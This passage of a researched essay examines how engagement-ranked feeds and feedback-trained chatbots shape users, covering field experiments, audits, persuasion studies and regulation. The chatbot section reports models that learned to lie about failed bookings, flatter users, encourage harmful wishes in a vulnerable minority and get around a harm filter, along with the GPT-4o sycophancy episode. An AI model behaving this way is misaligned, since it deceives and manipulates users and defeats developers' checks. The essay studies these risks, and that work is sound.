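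The experiment therefore provides fairly clear evidence that a feed changes people, but less clear evidence about the role of engagement. The algorithm favoured popular posts, but turning it on also brought in strangers' posts and whatever special rules X was applying at the time. Five months earlier, according to Platformer, engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's own posts. Musk's ownership is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since an earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company. But the two feeds differed in more than engagement ranking, so comparing them can't show how much of the effect that ranking caused. The researchers also saw only the system's output, so they couldn't tell whether it had learned that conservative users generate more clicks.

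The study also has some ordinary weaknesses. The researchers could directly check which feed people were using only if they had installed the extension. For the rest, they relied on self-reports, and about 85% of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. People who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7% against 20.9%), though the researchers' checks suggest that this did not produce the result.

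### Why turning it off does so little

The best-known experiments on feed algorithms found no detectable effect on political attitudes. As part of the 2020 election project that also removed political ads, academics working with Meta studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram. They moved a randomly chosen part of each group to a chronological feed for three months and left the rest on the ranked one. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) that users moved to the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, also found no effect on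 attitudes.

Gauthier and colleagues explain how these results can fit with their own. Suppose the algorithm shows a woman posts by an activist she has never heard of, and she follows him. If researchers then switch her to a chronological feed, she keeps seeing his posts because that feed shows the accounts she follows. The switch doesn't undo the algorithm's earlier effect on whom she follows. Most of Meta's participants had used ranked feeds for years, so the 2020 experiment measured the effect of turning the algorithm off rather than on.

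The X data support this account. People who turned the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal ones. The researchers estimated that posts by conservative accounts would have taken up 9 percentage points more of these people's chronological tab than for people who had never turned the algorithm on, an increase of 60%. This estimate is based on the few hundred people who ran the extension at the end. The explanation also fits experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed. In 2018, leaving Facebook reduced polarisation. In 2020, it reduced reported support for Trump, though not by enough to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

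Other explanations remain possible. People who deliberately chose X's chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm than people who never changed the default, in ways that age and education don't capture. X in 2023 was also more political than Instagram in 2020. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because neither found an effect on affective polarisation. A cleaner test would assign new users to one feed or the other when they join, before any algorithm has influenced whom they follow, but only a platform could easily do that.

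Experiments on individuals also miss the effects of changing a whole platform. If everyone's feed rewards angry posts, writers learn to produce more of them, and those posts reach people on the chronological feed too. Comparing these people with those on the ranked feed would miss this effect because it affects both groups.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that looked like YouTube and showed real YouTube videos. The recommendations were either politically balanced or slanted, and even heavily slanted ones had limited effects on people's views about policy. This is good evidence against the claim that a single evening of one-sided videos greatly changes people's policy views. However, participants used an artificial site, without the subscriptions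 and habits that build up over months, so the experiments could not have detected the slow process that Gauthier and colleagues describe.

Earlier worries about YouTube centred on "rabbit holes" that lead viewers to extremist channels. Later research found that people often reached those channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. This is evidence against the recommender being the main cause, although a subscription may have started with a recommendation.

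### Reordering the feed from outside

Some researchers have tested the effect of changing one kind of content rather than the algorithm as a whole. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reorders a user's "For You" feed on X before it reaches the screen. A language model checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed.

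The study took place in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days without changes, the extension altered feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people including a control group, it pushed these hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it added more of them. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each shift equals about three years of the recent rise in hostility between American parties. The version published in *Science* in November 2025, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, rounds the effect to two points in either direction.

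Surveys inside the feed also showed changes in mood. Anger fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale when hostile posts were scarcer and rose by about 5 when they were more common, but the emotional effects were gone by the final survey. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

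The lower ends of the confidence intervals are close to zero, at 0.15 degrees for the warming and 0.17 for the cooling. The sizes are also a little puzzling, because one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and the other saw only 23% more, yet their feelings moved by about the same amount. The researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. They recruited only Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and already saw at least some politics there.

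This experiment shows that the content of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents. Its evidence linking that change to engagement is weaker. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement may therefore spread hostility mainly by spreading political posts. The changes to the feed had no statistically significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X, though a larger study might have found a small one.

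In a later, longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms that might reduce conflict. A panel of judges picked the best, and the team added two of its own. They tested five algorithms on 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 election, on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. One algorithm ranked posts that showed curiosity or compassion higher, and another also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third replaced some political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. A fourth showed posts that defied stereotypes of the two parties, and the last inserted articles from reliable news outlets.

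Taken together, the five algorithms reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Only two algorithms had a significant effect individually, one that inserted news and one that raised constructive posts and lowered outrage. The researchers found no effect on knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents, well-being or support for political violence. They had named ten main outcomes in advance, and the polarisation result passed only the usual 5% threshold, so it needs replicating, though it agrees fairly well with what Piccardi and colleagues found.

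This experiment also bears on Chollet's worry, perhaps unintentionally. Its designers deliberately tried to shift people's attitudes in a chosen direction, with consent and good intentions, using language models to select content for months. The attitudes moved only slightly. A platform could probably do more. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people scroll on their phones, and apart from adding some posts it could only rearrange the 30 to 50 items the platform had already picked. More importantly, it did not use each user's reactions to identify which posts were changing her attitudes, and that feedback is supposed to be what makes Chollet's loop powerful.

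With the new feeds, people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Outsiders were able to increase time spent on X while making users slightly less hostile, which suggests that X's ranking wasn't already getting as much of people's time as possible, and that keeping their attention there doesn't require polarising them. However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, particularly with the inserted news and the posts that defied stereotypes.

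### What engagement ranking selects

Audits examine engagement ranking more directly by comparing the posts it picks with the posts people say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

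Tweets chosen by the algorithm were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological feed, and among political tweets the difference was 0.75. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). People liked the algorithm's tweets a little more than the chronological ones, but they liked its political tweets less.

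Users would rather not have seen the angry political tweets that the algorithm chose, which suggests it was not just giving them what they liked. Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the feed was evidently succeeding by its own measure. This is what one would expect if a system learns from people's quick reactions instead of their considered wishes.

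Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets each person said she valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on her opponents stayed about as common as before. Giving people what they ask for could therefore surround them with people they agree with without making them any fairer to their opponents. But the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and half of those came from the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include.

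The audit comes closer than the feed-switching experiments to isolating what engagement ranking does, because it also compares the algorithm's choices with what each reader says they want. But it measured reactions to single tweets, not lasting changes in people. Participants answered questions about roughly twenty tweets in a row, which is not how people normally read a feed. The audit also ran in the month when Twitter's engineers reportedly boosted Musk's posts, so the ranking may not have been based purely on engagement.

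A Stanford-led group compared feeds with people's values instead of their opinions of particular posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants completed a survey covering 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and the researchers scored the posts in their two feeds on the same values (Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, but X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with those values into the "For You" feed.

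Replies seem to be the main reason. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied to things they didn't. Only 6.8% of interactions were replies, 404 Media reported, yet they appeared to have an outsized influence on the ranking. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, according to Stuff, a South African technology publication. Democrats may have argued more with posts they disliked, or X may have had more conservative posts for them to argue with, but Epstein declined to guess at the reason.

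Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely accepted the diagnosis. In an X post quoted by 404 Media, he said that predicting replies had been the biggest source of "ragebait", and that giving much more weight to replies between friends had cut it by an order of magnitude. X has not published the data behind that figure. If the figure is right, X could greatly reduce ragebait by changing a weight while still ranking posts by engagement.

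The paper goes further and describes "runaway feedback loops" in which angry replies bring more posts to be angry about. The mechanism is plausible, and Bier's comment supports part of it. But the study was observational and compared the two feeds over a couple of months, so it could not track whether one person's replies made her feed steadily worse. It also did not test whether anyone's values changed. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* reports that, in related experiments with 141 and 250 people, users given controls for 19 values could build feeds that reflected what they cared about and looked very different from their engagement-based feeds.

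### A sleep campaign that taught the recommender

All these researchers worked from outside the ranking system or with only its output. Luo, Yao and Zhang, whose warning about short tests came up earlier, had data from inside a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Their paper appeared in 2026, but the experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022.

To encourage people to go to bed, the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos gently telling viewers it was late. It raised these videos' ranking scores between one and five in the morning for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once they had been served one reminder. The app serves a typical user about 400 videos a day, so the campaign barely changed anyone's feed.

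Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the boosted group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its total use 2.18% higher. After the boost ended, total use stayed a little under 1% higher for about six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks. People who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as one would expect if the reminders were responsible. Live-stream viewing, which the boost didn't apply to, also showed no effect.

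The researchers think the reminders revealed an interest that the recommender had missed. Before the campaign, it rarely showed celebrity videos to some users who would have enjoyed them, so it had little data on how they would react. The boost made it show them these videos. When those users watched, their reactions became training data, and the system began to recommend related videos after the campaign had finished.

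The logs contain signs of this. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up 3.9% more of the boosted group's recommendations than they otherwise would have, and anime 2.5% more, while books lost 2.4% and cars 1.8%. The categories that gained most were generally those that celebrity fans had been seeing before the experiment. People also became more likely to watch what they were shown, but the increase was spread across nearly all categories and didn't follow the same pattern. If the celebrities had simply advertised their own kind of entertainment, people's willingness to watch would probably have risen most in the related categories.

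This is the most direct field evidence here of the whole loop. The system showed people something different, they reacted, its later recommendations changed, and they then used the app more, even though the people running the campaign had wanted them to use it less. The learning step is still an inference, because the researchers saw the recommendations change but did not inspect the model that produced them.

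Some details also fit the explanation less well. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% in the weeks after the campaign, far less than games. The researchers expected the feed to change most for people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates were in that direction, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Part of the shift may also have a simpler cause. The platform's ranking depends partly on the time of day, so if people stayed up later for any reason, they would have received more of what the app recommends late at night.

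The effect is also surprisingly large for one clip of under thirty seconds, even with the recommender contributing. Being shown a reminder because of the campaign raised a person's late-night use that week by an estimated 93%.

Luo and colleagues believe the users already liked this kind of video, and that the recommender got a better estimate of their preferences without changing them. Staff added the boost, and the system learned from the results, as an ordinary ranking model would if engineers retrained it on the new logs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a recommender has learned to change people's preferences. It does show how one could, since it would learn from a post that created a new preference in the same way as from one that revealed an existing preference.

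### What a company could check

A platform could find out whether its system has learned to change people because doing so increases its reward. It would first have to disclose which user behaviour the training rewards, and for how long after each recommendation. If later behaviour is not rewarded anywhere, including in the tests that decide which version to launch, the system has little opportunity to learn such a strategy, whatever its effects on users.

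If later behaviour does earn credit, the company could train two copies of the same model on the same logs. The first would get the usual reward. For the second, engineers would keep the immediate reward but replace each user's later reactions with those of a similar user who had been shown something else. The second copy could then get no reward for how a recommendation changes the user. Engineers would look for posts that the first copy shows more often than the second, even though they attract fewer clicks at the time. This method borrows the idea behind context swapping and approximates the comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering.

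Such a difference could still be harmless, because the benefits of a dull first lecture also come later. To find out, the company would have to give each version to a random group of users for some months, then switch everyone to the same feed and compare their behaviour, as Google did in its research on ads. Surveying the same users regularly, starting before the experiment, would help show whether they had acquired new wishes or the system had only discovered existing ones.

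The company's archive of A/B tests could answer the same question about the slower selection of versions. Engineers could take pairs of versions that did equally well on the first day and check whether the one that later changed users more was also more likely to be launched. The archive would have to include rejected versions. It would also need to record what each version showed to whom and with what probability, so that outside researchers could separate a post's effect from the factors that led the system to choose it.

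## The same loop in chatbots

The argument about feeds applies to any system rewarded in training for people's reactions. Such a system can raise its score by giving people what they want, or by changing them so that they react more favourably. Many AI safety researchers therefore treat feeds as an early case of a wider problem that also affects chatbots. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) draw the parallel explicitly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A company can train a language model on users' reactions by releasing it, logging how users respond and retraining it, or by training it on simulated users. Companies already train recommenders in both ways, for similar commercial reasons.

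A chatbot has far more possible actions than a feed. X's system picks about 35 posts from a few thousand that other people wrote, while a chatbot writes its own message. Even with only two acceptable choices for each word, a 50-word reply could be written in about a thousand trillion ways. A chatbot also gets more information about the user, because people tell it directly about things like loneliness, which a feed has to infer from clicks. But a chatbot mostly waits for the user to bring up a subject, whereas a feed chooses the subject.

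### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues tested what a language model would learn if its reward were the user's approval, such as a thumbs-up. They started with Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

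They built four settings in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings.

| Setting | What earns a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Help with a booking | News that the booking worked, although the booking tool had failed | To lie about the booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
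| Advice on a harmful first step, such as trying smoking | A good mood after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks, so that the user goes ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The therapy and political conversations end after one reply, so the model gains nothing from changing how the user behaves later. Instead, the model exploits a weakness the user already has, much as a feed does with the man who watches videos until one in the morning. The advice setting is closer to user tampering, because the first reply influences what the user does, and that affects her later ratings. The researchers admit that this setting is unrealistic, since their simulated users always enjoyed the harmful step.

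In the therapy setting, the team also tested what happens when only a few users reward bad advice. The model received a short description of each user, which presented some as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else suitable advice. It still learned to target them in a further test where the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

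A made-up example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 98% of users approve of good advice 70% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time. The other 2% approve of good advice 30% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. A model that gives everyone good advice gets an average approval of 69.2%, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement gets 11.6%. A model that gives good advice to the first group and harmful encouragement to the second gets 70.4%. Training therefore favours the third model, although a company that tracked only the average would see approval rise by just 1.2 points.

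### How the safeguards held up

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which could have misled a developer. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on these tests.

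They then had another language model check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This behaviour is harder to detect because it sounds like ordinary concern.

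These experiments are two years old, and they used small models and no real users. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse than training over one or two, so the experiments provide little evidence about long-term planning. They do show that a short horizon does not protect users when their immediate approval is the reward. Later evidence comes from companies that trained models on the reactions of real people.

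### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory worked, and used newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the users' ratings probably made the flattery worse. It called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

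OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The company had no specific test for flattery, and the results of its general behaviour tests looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released it. The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the old version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

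Here, approval shaped the model twice, first as a reward in training and then in the A/B test that helped decide its release. The A/B test is an outer loop, like those that choose between versions of a feed. It was not an independent check on the training reward, because people who enjoy flattery will reward it in both. OpenAI's account describes how the model changed but includes no measurements of whether users changed, and the update was live for only a few days.

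The programmer Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Training on users' behaviour over a longer period might have penalised empty praise, as it can penalise clickbait. But it could also reward a chatbot for making people depend on it.

### Tuning chatbots for engagement

Meta has published two detailed accounts of training chatbots on signs of engagement. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training on the heart emoji that people can add to a reply from Meta AI, the company's assistant. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team chose hearts partly because they predicted retention. People whose share of heart reactions on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation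 doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then added its score to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the larger weight on hearts got 28% more of them. Its tone became more positive and bubbly, but it scored worse on helpfulness and safety. Users tend not to reward a refusal, even when refusing is right. Training too hard for hearts produced repeated endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use a heart to close a conversation.

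*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project on the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's engineers optimised 15 successive versions for engagement. The best results in week-long A/B tests were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much they used them, counting only those who used them at all.

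The design resembles Kuaishou's OneRec in that reinforcement learning scores one reply at a time. The main reward comes from paid annotators who judge which of two replies is more engaging. Nie and colleagues found users' own reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward, and used them mostly to select training examples. One such signal was the predicted chance that the user would write again within ten minutes. The training does not reward a reply for how it changes the user over several days, though the week-long tests could favour a version that changed users over that time.

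Version 12 showed the risk of optimizing such a reward too hard. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user conversations, but the amount of use fell by 2.9%. The team now tries to keep that rate below 65%. Meta thus tunes this chatbot for engagement and repeatedly retrains it on recent conversations. Its report measures how much people use the chatbot, but not whether their beliefs or wishes change.

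### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

Persuasion experiments test more directly whether a chatbot can change minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters. Each persuader discussed a British policy with a stranger by text. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a non-political chat, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a non-political chat, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

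The advantage seems to come mainly from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply on average and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims.

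Knowing the user may matter less. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the evidence on personalisation as conflicting, because one study found that messages tailored to a person's psychology were much more persuasive and another found only small gains. But the experiments by Williams and colleagues show that a system can also use what it knows about someone to decide whether to manipulate them.

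*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which conversations with AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The weak effects of political ads in 2020 are therefore a poor guide to how much a chatbot can persuade someone who agrees to discuss politics with it.

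In all these tests, the researchers arranged the conversation that came first. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the slower influence that people fear from a company with a hidden aim. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks without persuasion. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other users had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

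| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The one-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The broader measure of attitudes did show a small effect, but only just.

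One reason is that the covert assistant rarely had a chance to argue. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of its users never saw basic income mentioned. The average user saw it mentioned in two or three conversations and read perhaps 100 to 160 words about it in eight weeks, fewer than in the single open conversation. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who received the argument, and users whose habits gave the assistant more chances to argue were no more persuaded.

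### What the gap implies for slow influence

The result is good evidence against one version of the fear, that occasional hints will add up to a large change before anyone notices. Weekly surveys detected no effect and no sign of growth. Users were also slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it, though their actual use didn't detectably fall.

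But some of the gap comes from timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while many users had seen their last covert argument days or weeks earlier. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after open persuasion, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21-point shift faded by the same proportion, about three points would remain, much closer to the covert result.

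Velez and colleagues found a more worrying result in a side experiment. In the third week, they paid everyone to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some users a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later. A slanted answer can evidently have a lasting effect when people are already discussing the subject. A company that wanted to influence its users might therefore do better to slant answers to questions they often ask than to raise a subject of its own.

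The experiment also left out the feedback in Chollet's loop, because the assistant followed fixed instructions and nobody retrained it on which arguments had changed people's minds. A company could retrain a model this way, and could train one specifically to persuade.

The finding applies only partly to feeds, because a feed can show posts about basic income every day, even if the user never raises the subject. Still, the experiment that reordered feeds for up to six months to reduce hostility also changed attitudes only slightly.

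### Feeds of generated content

A feed that wrote its own posts would choose the subject, as a feed does, and compose the message freely, as a chatbot does. Companies have built part of this. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Sora, an app for sharing short AI-generated videos, to win some of the attention and possibly advertising money that such videos attract, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). Meta started a similar feed, Vibes, in which "nearly everyone involved is a bot" (Dorn, *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, 2025).

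In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app, which used a great deal of computing power, to concentrate on other products (Axios, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). Users had supplied the ideas for Sora's videos by typing prompts, whereas a system that fully closed the loop would choose the idea for a video itself, make the video for one person, and use her reaction to plan the next.

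Generated videos have spread through ordinary feeds. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a wave of explainer videos in autumn 2026, which people make by having a language model write a program that draws every frame. Its first author used to need five days for a five-minute science video and now helps make three to five videos a day. A ranking system therefore has many more items to choose from, and their makers can quickly produce more of whatever it ranks highly. The platforms have published no figures for these videos, so outsiders can't tell how much of a typical feed they fill.

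## What designers, lawmakers and courts have tried

A feed that changes its users has to observe them, receive a reward based on their reactions and control what they see next. Designers have mostly experimented with the reward. Lawmakers and courts have mostly limited what a feed shows and when. Nearly all the American measures of 2026 protect only people under 18. Some rules don't change the feed but let outsiders inspect it.

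### Limits on profiling

A ranking system needs data about a user to adapt to them. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) therefore requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of their feeds that doesn't use profiling (the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour). The Act also bans ads based on profiling when the platform knows the user is a minor.

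A feed without profiling only helps if people can find it and it stays on. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed. The court ordered Meta to let Dutch users make a lasting choice of feed, and Meta said it would appeal.

American federal law mainly restricts collecting data from children under 13, which requires a parent's consent. The states that sued Meta in 2023 accused it of routinely breaking this rule (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The settlement that ended their case in August 2026 does little about older teenagers' data. The privacy group EPIC objects that Meta may continue collecting behavioural data to work out what keeps users in the app.

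New Mexico won a larger sum in a separate case about Meta's public statements. A jury found that the company had misled Facebook users 43,899,720 times about their data, misinformation, hate speech and other matters. At up to $5,000 each, the penalties came to about $219 billion, which District Judge Francis Mathew cut to $25 billion on 21 October 2026 (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The penalty is for false statements, so a company could presumably keep profiling users if it described the practice honestly.

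Keeping sensitive data away from a recommender wouldn't be enough anyway. Sparr's simulated recommender shifted people's politics using only post categories and clicks.

### Ranking by survey answers

Designers can also leave the data unchanged and reward the system for something other than engagement. A platform can ask a small share of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and add the prediction to the ranking formula.

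In the earlier example with X's August weights, the provocative post about rents scored 0.210 and the harbour photograph 0.099. Suppose the model predicts a 40% chance that the viewer would call the post about rents worth her time, and a 70% chance for the photograph. The photograph goes on top if the weight of the survey term is above

(0.210 − 0.099) / (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.37

The company loses some engagement by doing this, because the viewer is much less likely to reply to the photograph.

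The feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated preferences was less angry but more one-sided. Their audit couldn't measure how much less people would use a platform over time if it ran such a feed.

Facebook has deliberately reduced engagement at least once. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in early 2018 that showing fewer viral videos had cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. The company had good reasons to move away from passive viewing, but it replaced one measure of engagement with another. Its new formula favoured comments and reshares to encourage what it called meaningful interactions. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Facebook's researchers had found the change was rewarding outrage.

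Survey answers are harder to provoke than comments, but they are still reactions to the feed. A system trained over a long horizon could raise satisfaction scores by changing what satisfies people, as with Alice, who ended up content with her fast food. The penalties on preference shifts discussed earlier address that problem more directly than surveys do.

### Rewarding agreement across groups

Some designers want ranking to reward approval from people who usually disagree, an approach they call bridging. One post might win approval from 60% of left-wing users and 5% of right-wing users, and another from 30% and 25%. The first has the higher average, 32.5% against 27.5%. A system that multiplies the two rates instead would score the first post 0.03 and the second 0.075, so the second would rank higher.

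For a left-wing viewer, this cuts the chance of approval from 60% to 30%. An ordinary personalised feed would never do this, since it optimises only for that viewer's approval.

The best-known working example is X's Community Notes, which lets users write corrections to posts and rate one another's. Its basic model explains each rating as

baseline + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

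The system learns all these numbers from the ratings. If only one side likes a note, the product of the two viewpoints accounts for most of that support, and the note's quality number stays low. Under its published rules, X shows a note to everyone once the note's quality number reaches about 0.40. The system decides which notes appear but doesn't order the feed.

Stray and colleagues tested five feed algorithms. The bridging algorithm had no significant effect on polarisation by itself, but the five together barely changed the time people spent on the platforms, which is encouraging for a company willing to try bridging.

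### Letting users set the goal

Chollet's 2018 essay proposed that a feed show users the goal it optimises for and let them set that goal, for instance to learn more about a subject they choose. Under the proposal, the feed would also display how long they had spent on it and try to get them to leave once they passed a daily target.

The earlier trials of controls for 19 values showed that people can use such settings, but most might not bother. Platformer quotes a Bloomberg report about a Meta employee who told his manager that few people were using safety features. The manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect the company against upcoming lawsuits.

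How much engagement a company loses depends on what its users ask for. In an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, people who could set their own phone limits cut their screen time by 16%, which gives a rough idea of the loss. If a feed cut everyone's use by that much, the company would lose far more engagement than from any ranking change described above.

Letting users set the goals addresses Chollet's worry fairly well, because the operator no longer picks the target. But it doesn't remove the incentive to change people. A feed set to maximise learning could score better by steering its user towards subjects in which progress is easy to measure.

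### Time limits, autoplay and non-personalised feeds

American states have obtained more from Meta by restricting the parts of the app around the ranking system. On 26 August 2026, about a week into a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. The table compares the product changes in the settlement with those in a court order New Mexico won three weeks earlier and with California's SB 976, a law on "addictive feeds" that also applies to other platforms.

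| Rules for under-18s | Meta settlement | New Mexico order against Meta | California's SB 976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit | 90 hours a month | One hour a day by default |
| Night-time | App blocked from midnight to 6 am, unless a parent lifts the block | No notifications from 10 pm to 7 am | No notifications from midnight to 6 am without a parent's consent |
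| Personalised feed | On, but the user can choose another | No change | Off, unless a parent consents |
| Autoplay | On, but the user can turn it off | No change | No rule |
| Status | Approved in August, with six months for the changes | Meta said it would appeal | In force in part, under appeal |

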